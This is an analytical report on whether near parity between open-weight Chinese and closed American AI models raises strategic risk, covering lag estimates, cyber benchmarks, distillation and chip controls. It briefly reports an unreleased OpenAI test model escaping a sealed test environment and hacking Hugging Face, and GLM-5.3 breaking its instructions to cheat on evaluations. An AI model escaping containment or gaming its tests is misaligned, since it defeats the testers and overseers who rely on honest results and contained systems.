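# Does parity between open and closed AI models raise or lower strategic risk between rival states?

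## Open and closed AI models, and what strategic risk between states means

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained model itself, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Developers of closed models keep them on their own computers and let outsiders use them only through a service, or not at all. In 2026 the strongest publicly available models are closed and come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The gap is small, at four to seven months by the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

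The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Parity means a lag close to zero, and near parity means a lag of a few months, which is roughly the situation in 2026. Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a source of national power, so this matters to generals and diplomats as well as investors. Officials and analysts disagree about whether near parity makes the rivalry safer or more dangerous.

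### What a download gives away

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until together they turn a question into a useful answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

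Closed models differ in how much access they allow. A company can keep a model to itself, offer it inside an app, let programmers send it requests from their own software, or let customers adjust it while the weights stay on the company's servers. A model is open-weight when the developer publishes the weights for download. Many people loosely call such models "open source". Open-source software normally comes with its code and a permissive licence, whereas most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data. Even People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), which celebrates Chinese "open source", explains that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights.

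A customer of a closed service sends requests to the developer's machines and gets answers back. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, change the model overnight or end the service. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), and for a time customers had no copy to fall back on. Someone who downloads an open model has a copy, and can run it where nobody else sees their data and retrain it on examples they choose, which engineers call fine-tuning.

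Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can undo that training or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken these safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for something harmless.

This freedom has defensive uses too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased test models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open models. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, report that Hugging Face used an open model of Chinese origin to fight off the intrusion. The guardrails on the commercial closed models blocked the necessary security work.

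Anyone who downloads an open model still needs enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled that same month, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot itself ran short of machines and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. So the people who gain most from a very large open model are those who already own or rent a lot of hardware, notably governments.

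A developer cannot take back a released open-weight model. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete it from their sites, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone determined enough can find a copy that somebody else has stored or reposted. The developer also cannot force people who already have the old version to install a fix. Licences are a weak substitute for this control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but researchers allegedly adapted them for Chinese military purposes. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as proof of how little developers can enforce such terms.

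Publishing a model's weights matters to rival states because it gives all of them the same access. An American agency can download Kimi K3 as easily as a Chinese one can. The Chinese government has no such access to the weights of Anthropic's Claude unless someone steals them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft.

### How the split arose, and where it blurs

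A few years ago the leading open-weight models were American. People who wanted a model to build on usually started with Meta's Llama family. Chinese developers were among those who published alternatives, including Alibaba, which began releasing weights for its Qwen models in 2023.

The change came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that matched OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks. Other Chinese firms followed. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models that June. By September Qwen had replaced Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, according to a Stanford analysis summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

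In 2026 the Chinese releases came close to the frontier. GLM 5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of about a dozen tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then scored 57, three points below the best closed American model. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported the publication of K3's weights on 27 July, and Moonshot released the full weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. Closed models still came first, though. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a Chinese blog post published in translation by ChinaTalk, notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out in early June, before the Chinese models that approached its scores.

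Chinese AI models are generally open and American ones closed, but there are many exceptions. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight releases since GPT-2 in 2019. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes an open-weight family called Nemotron, and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made its debut in July 2026 with an open-weight model, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* noted.

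Alibaba has gone back and forth on releasing its models' weights. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was its first major model without open weights (Jordamøn 2026, *The open-source runway*), and more closed models followed in the spring. Z.ai also kept a model closed around that time, and ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* interpreted this as a general shift. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) made the same observation in May. K3 came out in July, and in August Alibaba said it would publish the weights of its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max (Global Times, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Forecasts of Chinese openness based on the last two or three releases would have been wrong repeatedly.

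These exceptions matter because the gap between open and closed models is not the gap between China and the United States. If every Chinese laboratory stopped publishing its models, open-weight models would fall further behind closed ones, but the Chinese army would lose nothing. If OpenAI published its best model, the lag would vanish and every state with enough chips would gain, including China. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, complained to Rogin and Frankel that Washington confuses the two. He worries about Chinese open-source models because they are Chinese, regardless of how their makers release them.

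### What strategic risk consists of

Strategic risk is the danger that rivalry between states ends in war, coercion, a reckless race or a catastrophe neither side wanted. Several mechanisms can produce these outcomes, and near parity between open and closed models may strengthen some and weaken others.

The most familiar source of strategic risk is relative power. A state whose models are better at finding targets or breaking into networks may be able to bully its rival, or may think it can win a war. Anthropic expects a government that controls a newly capable model to deploy it within weeks. If so, a lag of a few months could matter.

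Dependence creates risk more slowly. Rogin and Frankel describe the worry that Chinese models will be built into the software of hospitals, banks and armies abroad, giving Beijing influence over technical standards and safety rules for decades. Countries that rent closed American models face a different risk because Washington can have the service switched off.

Published models also give capabilities to third parties, since a terrorist group or a small hostile state can download whatever the two great powers can. Neither government may be able to stop an attack that harms both. Two laboratories with similarly capable models may also skip safety tests to get ahead. This behavior, called racing, can cause an accident without any hostile intent.

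Preventive force is the most violent possibility. A state that expects to fall permanently behind may sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres while it still can. Finally, cooperation may fail because each government suspects the other would cheat, even if both would prefer slower and safer development.

### The security dilemma

Racing, preventive force and failed cooperation share an underlying cause, the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argues that when no authority above states can enforce their promises, much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, even if that state only wants to keep what it has.

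Jervis's example is the British navy. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but the warships Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts, cut their trade and isolate their colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British saw it as directed against them. Jervis says they were right, but the Germans were well aware that their trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet, and the British overlooked this.

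The same AI capability can look defensive to some people and threatening to others. Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security flaws in one month than in the whole of 2025. To Firefox users, that looks like protection. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared it to the other side mounting a fully automatic Gatling gun.

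For Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends heavily on how much a state would be harmed if it showed restraint and its rival did not. A state that could survive that outcome can wait and see what its rival does. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US margin of safety was large enough that the country would be in no danger even if the Soviet Union gained a lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

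But Jervis warns in the same passage that if a state gets its margin by being much stronger than everyone else, it can use its security to exploit them. The others then grow apprehensive and arm. He thinks it is best for a state to be hard to hurt but unable to use its safety to menace anyone.

### Two opposed intuitions about parity

Jervis's margin of safety and his catch correspond to the two things people tend to say about near parity in AI.

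One argument is that parity removes the fear of a monopoly. A government that sees its rival approaching sole possession of a decisive technology has reasons to steal, sabotage or strike, and those reasons weaken if it has something nearly as good. Published weights strengthen the reassurance, since nobody can take the copies away. Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and Xinhua blames the closed approach for letting a few companies and nations monopolise the technology's benefits and risks. Both have an obvious interest in praising what Chinese companies do, but the same worry can be reached from the American side. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

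The reassurance applies only to models both sides can see. OpenAI's July disclosure concerned an unreleased model, and a follower that matches every product on the market may still fear the models its rival has not released.

The opposite intuition is that parity leaves the leader no time for caution. If a rival is two months behind, a laboratory that spends three months on extra safety testing loses its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this argument most prominently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. But in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China, because beyond that, Chinese projects that have not slowed would pull ahead. Anthropic would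 like a lead of 12 to 24 months, and warns that in a close race firms would rush releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also has an interest here, since its closed models compete with the Chinese ones, but that does not affect whether the argument is sound.

Its weak point is the assumption that a leader with more room would use that room. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She notes that the measured lead had lasted a year, yet they still talked as though China were about to overtake the United States.

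The two intuitions can both be right, because they concern different governments. An 18-month lead might give American laboratories time to test their models properly but make Beijing panic, while parity might calm Beijing but rush the Americans. The reception of Amodei's essay in September 2026 illustrated some of the difficulty. President Trump rejected a slowdown even though the United States was ahead, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-owned Global Times treated the proposal to slow down as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

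## How far open models trail closed ones

If Amodei is right that a country can safely slow down only by the length of its lead, deciding how much to slow down requires measuring that lead. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to ten. They differ mostly because the testers gave the models different tasks and counted the months differently.

### Months and points

To measure an open model's lag, a tester finds the first closed model that scored at least as well and subtracts the release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score at least as well.

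Raschka counted again on 3 December and got 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. A figure therefore understates the typical lag if taken on launch day and overstates it if taken just before the next launch.

The count also measures only how long ago closed models first reached the level that open models are at now, so it doesn't predict when open models will match the best closed model at the time. In December that was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 points to K3.1 Pro's 337.

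Those 31 points are another way to express the gap. Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the closed models improve. If they gain 2 points a month, an open model that is 8 points behind is 4 months behind. If the closed models then speed up to 4 points a month and the open developers stay 4 months behind, the capability gap doubles to 16 points.

Closed models have been improving faster. On Raschka's index, they took 84 days to climb the 14 points from the level of Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, to that of K3.1 Pro. Over the next 93 days they reached 31 points above K3.1 Pro. This measurement is rough because it depends on a handful of releases, but a longer record of hacking ability also shows progress speeding up. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm,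 rated models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in hours of expert work. That length has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus puts open models 5.7 months behind closed ones, which at the newer pace means closed models can handle tasks twice as long as open models can, compared with one and a half times as long at the older pace.

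Whether to measure the gap in months or in performance depends on the purpose. A bank estimating how soon criminals will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best needs the gap in months. An army whose model will face a rival's needs to know the difference in performance between the two at that time.

Open models can also nearly match closed ones on benchmarks while remaining months behind. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, found that closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, after DeepSeek published R1. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind closed models at its release. Both can be right if closed models had gained little on Mozilla's chosen benchmarks during those four months. By mid-2026, the gap Mozilla measured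 had widened again to 3.3 points.

### General ability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of about three months, or 7 points on the index, since the start of 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

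Epoch avoided the launch-day problem by taking the best open model available on each day of the period and finding the last date on which the best closed model had been no better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch required a strictly higher score. Eight points is also roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. People usually quote the four-month figure, but Epoch's data would support a longer one.

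The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI used a method from school examinations, in which each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, then scales ability so that 400 points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

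V4 Pro matched the ability of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The next leading Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory finds a new method and narrowing as others work out what it did and copy it. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models caught up with the first closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the era before. DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Moonshot needed 4.8 months to pass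 Claude Opus 4.5, whose release the paper treats as the start of the current era, in which models carry out long tasks by themselves.

The halving depends a good deal on that choice of starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, mocked this kind of extrapolation. Extending the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's best-known index gave a lag of zero on 3 December 2026, but across 18 separate benchmarks the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count stood at 93 days. Raschka's launch-day figures were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. A lag of a few months that shrinks and grows with each release fits this record better than steady convergence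 does.

### Hacking

The most detailed tests concern cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months before.

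AISI also runs simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Together these results give the published lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for open models from the first nine months of 2025. AISI gives the cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them, and because a model that stops halfway may lack hacking skill or just be bad at sticking to a long plan.

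GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match those jumps.

Early evidence on the gap comes from Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested together within days of its unveiling in July. One of the tests was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a version of V8 that contains it and has to turn it into the most powerful attack it can. The score reflects how serious the attacks are. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target.

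The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 a score of 32% and GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. The leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They reached the highest level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never reached it.

The difference was smaller on The Last Ones. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and UK AISI and CAISI call the whole assessment preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements limited what they could run. They did not convert the result into a lag in months. But GPT-5.5 had scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment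 of GLM-5.2, so K3's weights came out at least three months after a closed model that did better on that test.

The strongest open model for hacking in the autumn was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent evidence gives a similar result. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index restricted to cyber tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. The two estimates may differ partly because Fasano and colleagues wrote at the end of September and Barry in the middle of October. Both date the equivalent closed models to the spring. GLM-5.3 had therefore matched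 much of April's jump by the autumn, but Anthropic and OpenAI had advanced further by then.

### Why the estimates disagree

Prior exposure to the tests accounts for a good part of the spread. Developers can train models on problems that resemble a public benchmark, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in training data by accident. Both are much less likely when testers keep their questions private.

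According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched closed models that were two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included some unpublished ones, found that V4 Pro matched closed models that were eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, V4 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

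A wider comparison in spring 2026 shows the same pattern, with open models trailing by roughly 8 to 10 months across eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months across nine public ones. Hosting problems may exaggerate the private figure. To protect their questions, testers often run a Chinese model through another hosting company instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can lower the scores without anybody noticing. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on machines it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own scores. It still found an eight-month gap, so the private tests deserve more weight than the public ones as a guide to unfamiliar work.

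Easy tests also hide differences between models. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100%. A developer can make almost any two good models look alike by including many such tests in an average.

Testers must also decide how long a model may work, and they usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When Lyptus raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A low limit can therefore hide most of what a model can do, but it doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between two models. When AISI repeated its short tasks with 20 times the tokens, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models.

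The remaining technical issue is elicitation, which means finding the instructions, tools and settings that make a model perform best. Z.ai recommends a particular wording for mathematics questions, and GLM-5.2's scores in CAISI's tests were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI did no special tuning for the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A government that spends several months adapting an open model to one purpose might get considerably better performance from it than a tester does in a week.

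The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures for three security tests. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities, with 84.5% to 83.8%, but fell well behind at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into an attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54% to Mythos 5's 78%. In a six-hour test of the same skill, it finished 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247.

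Kimi K3's performance is similarly uneven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong results on self-contained technical problems, including browser exploitation, from a company that ran its own copy of the model. Outside security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA pieces.

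*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a later round of Irregular's testing, GLM-5.3 broke its instructions to get some of its results. A tester who looked only at the final score would credit the model with an ability it had not shown.

### What the laboratories have not released

All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test. A laboratory can use a model as soon as training ends, and may wait months before selling it. Cloutier and colleagues put that delay at 218 days for GPT-4. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume training ended in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public got Fable 5.

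The gap between the models developers have internally is the public lag plus the closed developer's delay before release, minus the open developer's delay. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5, the first closed model at Ergo's level. Adding Fable 5's assumed delay of 114 days gives 289 days, or nine and a half months, minus however long Amazon held Ergo back. If both companies had waited equally long, the internal gap would also be 175 days. Cloutier and colleagues discuss the objection that Anthropic and OpenAI spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Z.ai. If so, the real gap is larger than the published one by the extra testing time.

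Unreleased models can widen the gap further. Epoch's database lists an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 but did not release, and the entry has no index score. The OpenAI test model that broke into Hugging Face in July was also unreleased. Epoch AI says that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so its estimate of the gap may be too low. Nobody outside the companies can say by how much. This matters more to governments than to customers, because a state can benefit from models its companies have not released.

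Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the published ones may understate China's position. Epoch's data in May showed little sign of this. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through the company's service, scored 149, and the open Kimi K2.6 scored 152. That comparison predates Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba has kept closed.

### Whether "parity" is a fair word

The evidence for parity was strongest in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in tests by the evaluator Arena. K3 also placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking. It outscored Fable 5 on the combined tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the current era.

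Yet Cloutier and colleagues kept using Fable for their daily work, partly, they say, because Anthropic has built better software around it, and partly because developers can easily train for public benchmarks. A week after the Axios headline, the British and American testers published K3's score of zero out of 41 on the hardest kind of exploit. The gap between open and closed models had not been "erased" for the abilities that worry governments most.

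Among publicly available models, open ones nearly match closed ones overall and sometimes equal them at routine coding. They trail further on unfamiliar problems and long cyberattacks, where the better estimates mostly put the gap at around half a year or more. Even half a year is short by the standards of most military technology, but closed models became much better at hacking within a single month of 2026.

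The gap between open and closed models depends on the hardware a user can access. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated in a September report that they lag by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). That estimate applies to users who can reach the largest open models through a hosting service. In the same report, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

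## How Chinese laboratories keep up and why they publish their models

Chinese laboratories stay within months of the frontier with far less computing power than the leading companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two of the main Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Extra computing power usually produces better models, so the Chinese companies must be making up most of the difference in other ways. They do original research, copy other people's methods, train on the outputs of American models, and obtain American chips that the US government does not want them to have.

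How long near parity can last depends on how much chips, American models and good ideas each contribute to it. The US government can restrict chips and American companies can guard their models, but neither can do much to keep Chinese laboratories from using good ideas.

### Original research and copied methods

A company with few chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently. Kimi K3 contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, but uses only 16 at a time, so running it takes much less computation than its size suggests. Moonshot says that changes to the model's design and training let K3 turn computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did a year earlier. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at an American research institute and writes the newsletter Interconnects, traces one of those changes to academic work from late 2024.

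American laboratories are becoming more efficient too, so Chinese research narrows the gap only if it advances faster. Epoch AI doubts that it does. Finding better methods takes many experiments, and a company with ten times the computing power can run more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some of the field's most important inventions, including models that reason at length before answering, came from the companies with the most chips.

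Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it. After OpenAI released o1, its first full reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 calculations to train and guesses, with much less confidence, that o1 took ten times as many. A company that already knows an approach works can skip many of the failed experiments. It still has to train its own model, and if that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. American companies can copy Chinese ones too, most easily when the Chinese company has published its model's weights.

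Chinese companies also use those weights to catch up with one another. According to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, some people think DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and the other Chinese laboratories close the remaining gap through post-training. Pretraining, the expensive first stage, builds a model's general abilities from huge amounts of data, while post-training refines how it handles particular tasks. A company that starts from DeepSeek's weights can avoid most of the expense. This can't be the whole explanation, since Moonshot built K3 on its own architecture.

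Export controls don't stop any of this. American companies can reveal less about their methods, but Cloutier and colleagues expect followers to work them out sooner or later. AI itself may do more than secrecy to make copying less effective. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading companies will be able to speed up their own research considerably by running more copies of better models than their followers will have.

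### The dispute over distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. American companies say Chinese laboratories do this to their models without permission and on a huge scale. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic had earlier accused Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

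Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, not distillation. Other Chinese companies have denied the accusations or declined to comment. But there is also evidence of the practice from outside Anthropic and OpenAI. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) recounts that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese scientific papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. How much distillation helps is more debatable.

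Distillation can help a great deal on narrow tasks. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen on R1's outputs, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so distillation can't give a small model all of a large one's ability. The method also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

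Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. If the reduction were threefold, a company using distillation with a tenth of the leader's computing power could do about as well as a company with three tenths without it. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other work. This would fit CAISI's finding that Chinese models fall further behind on unpublished tests.

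Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to K3. He knows the field well and had met some of the team, but he based his judgment on the model's quality and the launch materials, before Moonshot had released the weights. Later reporting suggests distillation matters somewhat more than he thought. In November, people familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's development and helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5.

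Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offers a way to reconcile these views in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He says efforts against distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagships. The large pretraining runs behind a flagship depend on chips. So distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories a good deal of time and money, but they could still build strong models without it.

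It is hard for one company to stop distillation on its own. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distil, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's, according to one Reuters source. A laboratory can protect a model much better by keeping it private or selling it only to selected customers, but then it loses revenue from everyone else.

### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

China makes AI chips, but not nearly enough. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories have therefore relied on American chips, some of which they obtained legally. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American export limits.

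Smugglers also bring banned chips into China. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* estimated that $1 billion worth of banned chips entered the country in a few months of 2025.

Renting chips was simpler, because American law restricted their sale but not their remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Chinese companies also had fewer customers to serve than American ones, which Lambert thinks let them use a larger share of their chips for training. That advantage shrinks as their models become more popular.

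On 19 November 2026, the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced American computing power equivalent to more than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Some operators that already provide such access have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

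Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot were the only company publishing weights, and each of its major models came out three months behind the closed ones. If it released a model every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next launch and average six, whereas with a release every twelve months it would grow to fifteen and average nine.

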